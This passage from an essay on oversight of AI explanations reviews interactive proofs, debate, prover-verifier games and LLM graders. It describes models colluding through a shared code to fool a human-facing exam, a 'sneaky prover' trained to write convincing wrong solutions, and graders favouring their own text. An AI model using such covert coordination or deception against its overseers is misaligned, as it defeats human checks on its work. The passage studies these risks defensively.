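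The paper compares this to an interrogator checking two suspects' carefully prepared alibi. The interrogator questions them in separate rooms about randomly chosen details. Suppose they claim to have had dinner together but failed to agree beforehand on 20 of 100 details. If the interrogator asks both about the same ten details, the chance that at least one is a detail they didn't prepare is about 90%.

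One of the paper's constructions shows why neither prover should see the other's questions. The first prover commits to a yes or no by sending it in scrambled form, and the second later sends the key that unscrambles it. The scrambling depends on a coin flip that the verifier shows only to the first prover. The second prover can try to change the answer by sending a false key, but which false key works depends on the coin flip, so it has to guess and succeeds only half the time. Over 20 repetitions, its chance of guessing right every time falls to about one in a million. If it knew the coin flips, it would always succeed.

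Armstrong's exam relies on a similar separation, since the explainer doesn't know the question and the translator doesn't know the new evidence. But the exam lacks the guarantee that makes the proofs work, which is that the verifier will accept a false claim less than a third of the time, whatever strategy the provers agreed on beforehand. Nobody has shown that an exam can withstand every strategy two models might share, and the memorised code is one that could beat it.

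An exam therefore has to limit what the two models can agree on beforehand, which the proofs leave unrestricted. This is hard if the models were trained the same way, because they may already share many conventions. Two copies of one model don't need to discuss a convention if each can work out what it would do in the other's place.

The verifier can also undo the separation by accident. Crépeau and Yang call this *contamination* in *Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs* (2019) and illustrate it with a deliberately ridiculous protocol. The verifier gives the first prover a secret string, passes the prover's reply to the second prover, and accepts if the second can produce the secret. The provers can pass this test by having the first repeat the secret in its reply. Yang had already warned in a 2013 thesis, *Zero-Knowledge Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, that provers with no channel of their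 own can still communicate through the verifier.

An exam has the same weakness if it adapts to the examinee, as some computerised tests do by choosing each question based on the previous answers. The question setter can learn from those answers something about what the explainer taught. A setter rewarded for passes could then stay on topics the examinee knows. Crépeau and Yang note that earlier proofs avoid contamination by fixing the questions in advance, and an exam can do this too. They instead give each prover a separate verifier, and a final verifier, who talks to no prover, reads the results. For an exam, one member of staff could deal with the explainer and another with the question setter, while a third sees only the finished papers.

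### Conventions that models share without talking

Experiments on coordination give some idea of how much two models can agree on without exchanging messages. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on games in which players succeed by choosing the same option as someone they can't talk to. People often do this by choosing an option that stands out, such as 1, 50 or 100 from the numbers 1 to 100.

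The researchers measured the chance that two randomly chosen players would match:

*CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1)*

Here *n* is the number of players and *mⱼ* is the number who chose option *j*. If ten players split 7, 2, 1 and 0 over four options, the chance is (42 + 2)/90, or 49%, about twice what random choice would give.

The models often did as well as people or better, though people clearly outperformed them on one of the two sets of questions when asked to coordinate. Models from the same family coordinated substantially better. Giving a model more time to reason didn't help. After long deliberation, one model often chose the first option in a randomly shuffled list.

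Coordination between different models seems to be harder. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), Hayler and colleagues found that frontier agents coordinate well with copies of their own model but poorly with other models. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents regard whichever convention they choose as the only "natural" one, yet even two instances of the same model coordinated less well when they had different roles. This is mildly reassuring, since an explainer and a translator also have different roles.

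But none of these experiments tested whether two models can pass an answer through a person who doesn't understand it, which is much harder than agreeing on an option. They also don't show what would happen if the two models trained together for the same reward. Training would give them many chances to develop a convention they didn't start with.

### Which remedies work against a shared code

The easiest precaution is to keep the two models from sharing messages, files or memory. Every exam should include this, but it won't stop the models from using a code they both learned in training.

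*Freezing* the examiner, meaning that its developer stops updating it, addresses the problem more directly. If the translator always asks plainly, the explainer in the table scores 70% by teaching and only 50% by using a code. The developer has to freeze the examiner before the two models train together, because a translator that has already learned the code will keep using it. The explainer can still learn a frozen translator's habits, but the examiner can limit this leakage by occasionally changing translators.

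Separate training also keeps the examiner's updates from depending on the explainer's exam results. An examiner from another model family would probably share fewer conventions with the explainer, but the two models can still learn to cooperate if both continue to earn reward from the same exams.

Random pairing is a practical way to create the uncertainty that Armstrong wanted. Suppose the explainer faces one of ten translators, chosen at random after it finishes explaining, and only one of them uses the code. Using the code then gives an expected score of 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 50, or 54.5%, while teaching gives 68%. The code would have to work with more than four of the ten to score higher than teaching. Ten copies of one translator would provide no protection, since a code that worked with one would work with all. Even different models may share conventions. When Aharon and colleagues asked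 a mixed group of models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans, the group coordinated at least as well as people.

Rewarding the translator more when the person answers wrongly would remove its reason to cooperate with the explainer, but would also give it a reason to word the questions badly. It would be safer to reward the translator for wording that matches the formal question, regardless of how the person answers. An opposed reward suits a question setter better, since a setter can make an exam harder by asking about what the explainer left out. Debate uses opposed rewards, as do Merlin-Arthur classifiers, which include both a helpful and a hostile model.

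A third party can also check the wording. The checker needs to see the formal question and reject any wording that isn't about the dam. Rephrasing alone isn't enough, because the explainer and examiner can cooperate just as easily through "Does your figure exceed 209?" as through "Is your number greater than 209?" One test is to give the translated question to an engineer who knows the plan but hasn't heard the explanation. The engineer can say whether a school at 209 metres will flood, but can't answer a question about "your number" or the third object in a memory palace.

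Once a question has passed this test, rephrasing it helps by removing any hint in the translator's choice of words. If the rephrasing accidentally reverses the meaning of 3% of yes/no questions, the score of a person who would have got 80% only drops to 78.2%. Someone who relied on hints in the original wording will fall to about 50%.

These checks matter less for exams that need no translator, such as a code review. In those exams, the question setter can help the explainer mainly by choosing which topics to ask about. This is another reason to have people set the topics and to pick the questions by a random draw that neither model controls.

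## Setting the examiner against the explainer: debate and prover-verifier games

A question setter rewarded when the examinee fails will look for whatever the explainer left out. But people also fail questions for many reasons unrelated to the explanation, and the setter can exploit all of them.

### Rewarding the setter for wrong answers

The third AI suggested in the discussion of *True understanding comes from passing exams* is a setter of this kind, rewarded when the explainer can answer a 50-50 question and the examinee can't. The suggestion came without a formula, but the simplest one that fits is

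*R = (1 − |2t − 1|) + e − h*

*t* is the probability the translator assigns to "yes", so the first term is 1 for a 50-50 question and 0 for one the translator is sure about. The explainer answers correctly with probability *e*, and the examinee with probability *h*.

Suppose the third AI is choosing among four questions about the dam, each 50-50 for the translator. The explanation mentioned the village once, in passing.

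| Question | Explainer right | Examinee right | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the reservoir flood the village? | 95% | 60% | 1.35 |
| Will the river be above 11 °C at the lower gauge on 3 March of year seven? | 90% | 50% | 1.40 |
| Is it untrue that no well will fail to refill? | 95% | 30% | 1.65 |
| Will the first load of gravel contain an even number of stones? | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

The double-negative question earns the setter the most, followed by the river temperature question and then the village question. Even the gravel question, which nobody can answer, earns 1.00, because the setter gets the whole first term regardless of the other two terms. Multiplying the first term by *e* − *h* would fix that but leave the other three questions in the same order.

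The same comment raised the possibility of adding a term for whether the AIs can predict that the person will get a question right. A setter could, for example, score highest for questions that the person has an even chance of answering correctly, which would rule out very easy and very hard ones. But someone guessing on a yes/no question also has an even chance, so the question about the river temperature would get full marks. The idea works better with four options, where a guesser is right only 25% of the time.

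A more reliable repair is to try each question on *reference readers*, competent people who have the full plan but haven't heard the explanation. If a question counts only when nine in ten of them answer it correctly, the gravel question and the double negative are both rejected. The river temperature question still passes, since an engineer can look up the answer. People can reduce the reward for such questions by giving each topic a weight *w* and paying the setter *w*(1 − *h*) for each question that passes. With a weight of 1 for the village and 0.02 for river temperatures, the setter earns 0.40 for the village question and 0.01 for the river temperature question.

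Reference readers are expensive, but some screening of the questions seems necessary. In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built a system that reads a model's explanation and writes yes/no questions meant to expose contradictions in it. Three people rated each question. In the best version, 45% of attempts produced a fully sound question with the right expected answer, 30% produced nothing usable, and 25% produced a flawed question. A language model working alone produced fully sound questions 38.3% of the time, and another 45% of its questions were proper yes/no questions that couldn't have revealed a contradiction. On average, the share of fully sound questions fell from 37.5% when the system wrote one question per explanation to 21.7% when it wrote three. The test covered only 20 starting questions and used models that are now old, so current ones may do better.

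### What the explainer does in response

The weights also affect what the explainer teaches. Suppose the explainer has time for 12 topics, and the setter must pick a topic without knowing which 12. If the explainer skipped that topic, the setter gains the topic's weight and the explainer loses the same amount.

If 20 important topics and 180 trivial ones all have the same weight, the explainer's safest plan is to cover 12 of the 200 at random. Each important topic then has a 6% chance of appearing in the explanation. An adversarial setter that doesn't weight topics by importance therefore writes a bad exam and also pushes the explainer to teach trivia, such as river temperatures.

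With only the 20 important topics in play, each has a 60% chance. Now let four critical topics count five times as much as the other 16. The explainer does best when the setter can expect the same gain, *v*, from every topic. That means teaching a topic of weight *w* with probability 1 − *v/w*, and the probabilities must add up to 12:

*4(1 − v/5) + 16(1 − v) = 12*

This gives a *v* of about 0.48, so the explainer covers each critical topic about 90% of the time and each of the others about 52% of the time.

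Because the explainer nearly always covers the critical topics, the setter seldom gains by asking about them, and only about 5% of its questions are about them. An auditor reading the exam would therefore learn very little about whether the examinee knows that the village will flood. People should fix the number of questions on each topic and let the adversarial setter choose only which questions to ask within each topic.

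A setter with opposed rewards can also search the explanation for gaps to ask about, whereas a neutral setter that reads it tends to ask about what it covers. In this example, an explainer that expects such a search will cover all four critical topics every time, because the setter would be sure to find a missing one. But the score then no longer estimates how much the person knows. Someone who has learned 11 of 20 facts could get every question wrong if the setter asks only about the other nine. The examiner would need to add some randomly drawn questions and report the score on those separately.

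### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way for people to supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers. A judge, who can be a person or a weaker model, decides which answer is right, and the AI that argued for it earns the reward.

For the dam, one AI might argue that the wells in the lower valley will run lower, and the other that they won't. The first cites a survey that predicts a three-metre fall in the water table. The second replies that the figure is for the upper valley. The judge could never have worked out the valley's groundwater alone, but can open the survey and see which part of the valley the figure covers. Debate assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, which would give the honest side an advantage once the argument reaches a claim the judge can check.

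A debater might exploit vagueness in this scheme by saying that the spillway can handle "an ordinary wet season" and settling on a meaning only after hearing the objection. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano addressed this problem in their 2020 write-up *Progress on AI Safety via Debate* by adding *cross-examination*, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know how the argument went on, so it can't choose the meaning that suits the debater later. If it says that an ordinary season includes the flood of 1998, the debater is bound by that answer.

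Cross-examination would also be useful in an exam. Before grading, the examiner could ask a copy of the explainer, saved at the end of the explanation, what "ordinary" covered. The copy hasn't seen the exam, so it can't choose a reading to make the examinee's answer correct.

### Whether debate helps the judge

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 people across five experimental conditions. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners. About half of the participants began with a false general belief, for example that such aircraft never existed. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns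 of up to 100 words.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain (p = .028). A comparison group questioned a single AI that argued for one assigned answer, an arrangement called *consultancy*, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. So having an opponent seems to matter. But 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the consultancy group started ten points higher, so it had fewer mistakes to correct.

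In another condition, the final question differed from the one debated, which makes the test closer to a comprehension exam. Participants might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, but the final score was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit transfers, since the final scores in the two conditions are almost identical. However, the uncertainty interval for that difference runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points, so the data are also compatible with people having learned very little that they could apply to a new question.

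Results for model judges varied more than the paper's title suggests. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the instructions gave half the judges a false belief, as in the human experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed about the same.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for mixed results like these. They used only model judges, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known solutions. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for spotting correct answers and spotting incorrect ones.

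Compared with consultancy, debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the other two, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in 16% to 31% with one, because it mostly summarised the critic's opinion. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

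A judge can reach the right verdict by adopting the critic's opinion, without understanding why it is right. A follow-up exam would reveal this, but a debate alone doesn't. Combining the two would take little extra effort, since almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals changed very few verdicts. An explainer could describe the dam, a critic could raise one set of objections, and the person could then take the exam. Conditions are fairly favourable for this, because earlier debate experiments had their clearest successes when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, and a resident who hasn't read the engineering reports is in much the same position.

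### Prover-verifier games

In a debate, the judge stays the same while the debaters compete, but a *prover-verifier game* also trains the judge. One model, the *prover*, writes solutions, and a weaker one, the *verifier*, estimates whether they are correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) traces the approach to 2021 work by Cem Anil and colleagues, which covered only yes/no problems and aimed to train provers to give convincing proofs when the answer was "yes".

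In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues extended the game to school mathematics. The prover's initial training used roughly a thousand times as much computing power as the verifier's. The prover earned reward for solutions that the verifier rated highly, but these had to be correct when it played the *helpful prover* and incorrect when it played the *sneaky prover*.

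One problem asks for the age of Shawna's father. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and the father is five times as old as Shawna. The helpful prover multiplied 3 by 3 and then by 5 to get 45. In a later round, the sneaky prover multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75, and it set out every step just as neatly.

Training alternates between the two models. The verifier first learns to tell the prover's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. The prover then practises both roles against that verifier, and its new deceptive solutions go into the verifier's next round of training. The verifier learns to catch them, so the sneaky prover has to find new ways to fool it. Training ends when the sneaky prover can no longer do so.

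The researchers also tested the solutions on people with limited time. These raters made nearly twice as many errors judging solutions from a model trained only for correctness as they did with a less heavily trained model. Solutions from the game stayed about as easy to judge as before. But the game improved accuracy only half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee give the resulting accuracies as about 60% with the game and 80% without it. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*.

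Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by splitting the prover in two. They first train a *solver* only to get the right answer, then freeze it. A second model rewrites the solver's solution so that the verifier can check it. (Kim and Lee call this model a translator, but it does a different job from Armstrong's.) In its faithful role, the rewriter must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it sees the correct answer and must argue for a different one.

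On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the faithful rewriter 56.9%. Kim and Lee's own version of an ordinary prover-verifier game reached 22.3%. But the rewriter kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, as its reward required, so their accuracies were bound to be close. Kim and Lee ran no test with human readers, so it is still unknown whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to check. The ordinary game's low score may partly reflect their setup, which they say left no room to reason before writing the proof.

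The split would suit an explainer well. One model could analyse the dam without pressure to keep things simple, and another could explain the result. But if the first model is wrong about the wells, a faithful explanation will repeat the error. Kim and Lee reduce the reward for making a wrong answer convincing, but their method requires knowing the right answer.

### When a helper and a judge share a code

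A cooperating prover and verifier can reach the right answer without the prover giving any real evidence for it. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with pictures of boats and islands. Sea and sky appear equally often in both kinds of picture. One model, Merlin, selects part of a picture, and a second model, Arthur, names the class from that part alone. If Merlin always shows sea for a boat and sky for an island, Arthur can learn to be right every time, even though neither sea nor sky is evidence for either class.

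This is the same memorised code, with patches of a picture instead of the red lamp. Wäldchen and colleagues prevent it by adding Morgana, a third model that picks parts of the picture to make Arthur give the wrong class. Arthur isn't told which model picked the parts and may answer "don't know". Once Arthur has learned that sky means island, Morgana can show the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur then does better by answering "don't know" when shown sea or sky, so Merlin has to show the boat.

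Two measurements on test data indicate how well this has worked. *Completeness* is how often Arthur gets the right class from Merlin's selections. *Soundness* is how often Arthur avoids a wrong class when Morgana selects. If *ε_c* and *ε_s* are the corresponding failure rates, and the two classes are the same size, then

*precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − kε_s / (1 − ε_c + kε_s)*

Precision is the chance that another picture containing the same selected part belongs to the same class. An uninformative part has a precision of 50%. If both failure rates are 5% and *k* is 1, the formula guarantees a precision of at least 90%. The guarantee drops to 71% when *k* is 6, and when *k* is 16 it is no better than the 50% of an uninformative part.

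The factor *k* rises when Morgana is weaker than Merlin at finding useful parts. It also depends on a quirk of the data. Suppose one class has six pictures that each show a different kind of fruit, and a seventh that shows six different fish. The other class swaps fruit and fish. Any particular fruit appears once in each class, so seeing it doesn't help Arthur tell the classes apart. But if Merlin shows fruit for the first class and fish for the second, Arthur is right on six of the seven pictures in each class, and Morgana can use this rule to fool him only on the seventh. Nobody yet knows how to check whether a large dataset has this quirk, so Wäldchen and colleagues have to assume that *k* is small.

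They also tried to make Merlin conceal a person's sex. They removed marital status and relationship from a set of census records, since Merlin could have used those as substitutes. They then trained Arthur to accept only men, let Merlin reveal one item from each record, and penalised Merlin for revealing sex. Without Morgana's influence on the training, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, so Arthur could still discriminate by sex without this being visible. With soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to revealing sex. A larger penalty stopped that, but Arthur's accuracy then fell to 45%, about what guessing would give.

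An exam could use the same test if the explainer only picked pages from the plan. Suppose the explainer and listener share a code in which a page about concrete means that the wells will run lower, and a page about the access road means that they won't. A hostile explainer could pick the other page, and anyone relying on the code would answer wrongly, while someone looking for evidence would say that neither page mentions the wells. The test is harder to interpret in an ordinary conversation, because a hostile explainer can make things up, whereas Morgana can only select parts of the actual picture. A sensible listener might answer wrongly because she believed a plausible lie, so her mistake wouldn't show whether she had been using a code.

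### Why the random choice has to stay hidden

*Graph non-isomorphism*, a standard example from computer science, shows how much can depend on hiding the verifier's choice. A graph is a set of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. Suppose a powerful prover claims that two large graphs are not isomorphic, and the verifier can't work this out alone.

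The verifier flips a coin to pick one of the two graphs, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which graph the shuffled copy came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, the prover can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the copy could equally well have come from either, so the prover is right only half the time and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row.

If the prover sees the coin flip, it can answer correctly every time whether or not the graphs differ, so its answers are no longer evidence that they do. Computer scientists have since found ways to prove the same claim with public coin flips, but those proofs use different questions. The prover must still be unable to prepare for the particular challenge, so in an exam the draw can be public as long as it comes after the explanation.

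After ten correct answers in the graph example, the verifier has good reason to believe that the graphs differ but does not know how they differ. Similarly, the residents of the valley could come to trust a claim about the dam without being able to say what it means for their houses.

### When the verifier is a person

A person, unlike a computer, sometimes carries out a check incorrectly. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out how these mistakes affect the guarantee. In their main example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, draws one at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. The organiser also records the draws and results in a note that the AI doesn't see.

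If a schedule with a conflict has *J* requirements, a random check that the organiser carries out properly will miss the conflict with probability of at most *q* = 1 − 1/*J*. If the organiser carries out a check properly with probability of at least *c*, the chance that a faulty schedule passes is at most

*q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)*

The organiser rejects the claim if any check fails. Otherwise, they continue checking until the product of the *q̄* values falls to the chosen risk of accepting a false claim.

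With 100 requirements, a *c* of 0.9 and a risk of 5%, *q̄* is 0.991 and the organiser needs 332 passed checks, far more than anyone would do in a sitting. A correct schedule also has to pass all 332. Assuming every human mistake leads to a rejection, it would do so 80% of the time only if people made no more than about one mistake in 1,490 checks.

Other examples in the paper assume better checks and more careful people. In one, each check misses at most 20% of false claims, and the person carries out the first check correctly 98.5% of the time, a rate that drops by 0.1 percentage points with each later check. With 2 to 11 checks, the risk of accepting a false claim stays below 10% and the risk of rejecting a true one stays below 20%. In another, someone checks the product of two tables of numbers. The paper assumes that redoing the whole multiplication is 93.8% reliable, which is too low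 for a 5% risk of accepting a false result, but five smaller checks meet that target.

These reliability figures are all assumptions that Zhang and colleagues didn't test on people. A person's average success rate wouldn't be enough, because the guarantee requires *c* to hold on every check, even when the AI presents accurate information in a way that makes mistakes more likely.

They do allow the organiser to follow up on suspicious answers, provided each round has a fixed chance of being a random check. An adversarial question setter could follow the same rule by aiming half its questions at gaps it has found and drawing the other half at random, though only the random half would support the guarantee.

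Simulations using a procedure from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) replaced the person with a second model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right answers and 15% of its wrong ones without any revision. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Its approval no longer indicated that an answer was right, although the form of the dialogue hadn't changed. Sedoc and colleagues therefore say that the formal guarantees don't apply to such models, which may defend wrong answers persuasively or miss flaws in them.

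### What carries over to a comprehension exam

| | Who earns reward, and for what | Where the truth comes in | What the person can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Each debater, for persuading the judge | Through whatever the judge manages to check | Choose the better-supported answer, perhaps without being able to answer a related question |
| Prover-verifier game | The prover, for solutions that convince the verifier; the verifier, for telling right from wrong | Through known answers, which train the verifier and decide whether each prover has done its job | Judge a written solution, though nobody has tested whether readers could solve the next problem |
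| Comprehension exam | The explainer, for the examinee's correct answers; an adversarial setter, for fair questions that the examinee misses | Through the answer key | Answer new questions alone, if the exam contains them |

The guarantees for the first two concern the judge's or verifier's decision. Kim and Lee prove that, when neither side of their game can do better, the verifier accepts the faithful rewriter's correct solutions and can't be fooled by incorrect ones. But that verifier has trained on thousands of deceptive solutions, and a resident who hears one explanation of one dam has not, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that she won't be fooled.

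Zhang and colleagues' rule could apply more directly to an exam, with "this person understands the plan" as the claim under test. It would need an upper limit on how often someone without understanding answers a question correctly. If such a person can only guess on balanced yes/no questions, the limit is 50%, and five correct answers in a row reduce the risk of a false pass to about 3%. But if the explainer has taught a code that works 95% of the time, someone who understands nothing will get five in a row 77% of the time. Reducing the risk below 5% would then require 59 correct answers in a row, and the examiner cannot know in advance which limit applies.

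## Deciding who holds the answer key and who grades

Five correct answers in a row mean little if the exam counts wrong answers as correct. Someone has to decide the right answer to each question, and someone has to judge whether the examinee's answer matches it. Suppose a resident being tested on an AI's explanation of a dam writes that the school "will go under" and is marked wrong. The answer key may be wrong about the school, or the key may be right and the grader may not have realised she meant it would flood. Writing a more accurate key takes better knowledge of the dam, while grading more accurately takes more careful reading, so the two jobs may suit different people or models.

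### Four sources for the answer key

| Source of the key | What a high score shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer's own beliefs | The explainer got its view across | The explainer earns reward for teaching its mistakes |
| A second model | The examinee agrees with that model | The two models may share mistakes |
| Human experts | The examinee agrees with the experts | Slow, expensive, and sometimes less informed than the explainer |
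| Later events or executable checks | The examinee can say what will happen | Many questions have no such check, or none in time |

In *True understanding comes from passing exams*, only the explainer knows the answers, so its estimates have to serve as the key unless someone supplies another. Suppose a share *k* of the explainer's yes/no answers are true, and the examinee gives the explainer's answer a share *r* of the time, whether or not it is true. Her score on the explainer's key is simply *r*. Her score on a true key is

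*kr + (1 − k)(1 − r)*

If *r* is 90% and *k* is 80%, she scores 90% on the explainer's key and 74% on the true one. If the explainer is right only half the time, she still scores 90% on its key but only 50% on the true one, which is no better than guessing.

Grading people against the explainer's own answers also gives it a reason to talk them out of true beliefs. Suppose the explainer has misread the groundwater survey and expects the wells to fill, while the farmer who has drawn water there for forty years correctly expects them to run lower. The explainer earns reward on this question only if it persuades her that the wells will fill.

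Armstrong imagined an AI whose probabilities the programmers could read directly. But with a language model, the organisers would probably have to ask the explainer for its answers, and an explainer in training could learn to give answers that are easy to teach.

A second model avoids this conflict of interest if its developer doesn't reward it for passes. It can also help find questions that need a person's attention. Suppose the explainer and the second model each get 90% of yes/no questions right, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Out of 100 questions, they will disagree on 9, which the organisers can send to an expert. They will agree on the other 91, but about 5.5 of those answers will be wrong. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on 18 questions and share only one wrong answer.

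Human experts are the best source of answers when the records are clear and a mistake would be serious, as with the question of who has to move. They are less reliable on the subtle parts of the analysis, which are the main reason for having an AI explain the plan. If the AI has noticed that ten years of rainfall records are too few and the expert hasn't, a resident who learned this from the AI may lose a mark for saying so. The experts should therefore record a reason for each answer, so that someone can reopen the question if a well-argued answer contradicts the key.

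An executable check can show what a function returns, but not what it should return. Some answers about the dam will come from events, but the valley won't fill for years. Until then, the organisers could use short-term measurements, such as a pumping test on one well, or have the explainer practise on old dams whose outcomes are known. Old dams are useful for this only if the explainer hasn't already read what happened to them.

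Events also involve luck. If the evidence gives the wells a 70% chance of running lower, an examinee who understands this will answer "yes" and be wrong 30% of the time. The luck averages out over many unrelated questions. For a single important question, it is fairer to ask for a probability or ask what the evidence supports.

### Fixed-choice and free-text answers

A program can grade a fixed-choice question by comparing the examinee's choice with the key, so nobody has to interpret her answer. But she can guess, or choose the right option for the wrong reason. For example, she might say that the school will flood because she thinks all the low buildings in the valley will.

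A free-text answer can show that mistake. If she writes that the school will flood because the water will reach 212 metres and the school stands at 209, she has shown her reasoning. Breuer and Meyer's *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2024), a thesis on automated exams, says that closed questions are popular partly because they are easy to grade, although research suggests that they test understanding poorly and encourage short-term memorisation. Programs that grade free-text answers by simple text matching reject correct answers with unexpected wording, so teachers rewrite the questions until they are effectively closed again.

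A free-text answer doesn't guarantee understanding either. The essay *Guessing the Teacher's Password* describes a student who answers "Waves!" when a teacher asks what light is made of. A physicist would give the same answer, but the student may not know what a physicist means by it. Similarly, a resident could write "one-in-200-year flood" without being able to say whether such a flood could happen next year.

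A sensible compromise is to ask for a choice and then a one-sentence reason. A program grades the choice, and the grader checks the reason against a *rubric*, a list of specific requirements such as "compares the water level with the height of the school". If the reason is worth half the marks, the grader's mistakes can affect at most half the score.

### How well models grade people's answers

Studies often report agreement between graders as *kappa*, which corrects for chance much as Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity does. If two graders each accept 80% of answers, they would agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Weighted kappa counts a large difference in marks more heavily than a small one. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which GPT-4 and human graders reached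 a weighted kappa of 0.68 on short answers.

Recent models can grade well with carefully chosen instructions. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) tried 523 sets of instructions across 15 models on 631 German-language answers by economics and medical students, which two to five people had already graded. Replacing one human rater with the best combination of model and instructions maintained or improved agreement on 91 of the 103 grading criteria. Trying so many combinations may make the best one look better than it would on new answers, and Baumartz and colleagues still recommend checking models against human graders.

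Other results are much worse. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the scores of two open models correlated with human scores at only 0.32 and 0.34. The correlation was about 0.48 for programming but close to zero for mathematics, probably because the models gave nearly every mathematics answer close to full marks. Informal wording and non-native phrasing both lowered essay scores. A farmer who understands the wells but writes as she speaks could lose marks in the same way.

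*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) analysed 890 results from studies in which models graded children's short answers to ten questions. The models agreed less with human graders on questions that depended more on meaning, such as reading comprehension, than on factual science questions. Questions that people found easy to grade were not reliably easy for models. Many of the results come from older models, and Hardy advises readers to trust the direction of these effects but not their size. The direction is still worrying for a comprehension exam, because its best questions ask people to apply what they have understood.

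A good answer key seems to make grading much easier. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), a model graded short answers by comparing them with a reference answer. Its kappa was 0.97 with one human grader and 0.93 with the other, and the two humans' kappa with each other was 0.95. But models wrote the answers, including the model that graded them, and these answers may have been tidier than a person's. In *Watson & Holmes* (2026), graders had example answers for each mark from 0 to 3. The automatic grader gave the same mark as a person 87.4% of the time, and two people agreed 88.6% of the time.

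Agreement among several models is weaker evidence. Baumartz and colleagues cite two studies in which models agreed with each other more than people agreed with each other or with the models. They also cite a medical study in which ChatGPT failed to identify incorrect statements in students' answers.

These studies are indirect evidence about exams on an AI's explanation. Their graders marked schoolwork, university answers or text written by models. No study tested people who had just learned a subject from a model related to the grader, and none involved training an explainer to raise the marks.

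### Credit for repeating the explainer's phrases

Two residents who both know that the school will flood deserve the same mark, even if one writes, "Inundation is expected, as the full supply level exceeds the site elevation," and the other writes, "It'll go under, the water's higher than the school." But if the first resident has borrowed the explainer's wording, a grader related to the explainer may find her answer more familiar and grade it more generously.

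*Familiarity bias* is a model's tendency to give higher scores to text that it finds more predictable. *Play Favorites* (2025) and *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) both cite experiments that found it, and the second also cites evidence that automated essay graders favour GPT-written text over human-written text. But predictability explains only part of a judge's preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that model judges tended to prefer less surprising text, with a correlation between surprise and preference of about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Those judges were comparing answers in different languages, and their preference for one language remained after allowing for predictability.

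A strict rubric might seem to prevent favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with twelve judges and requirements that a program could check, such as "no commas". They looked only at requirements that an answer had failed, and calculated

*ratio = share wrongly passed in the judge's own answers / share wrongly passed in unrelated models' answers*

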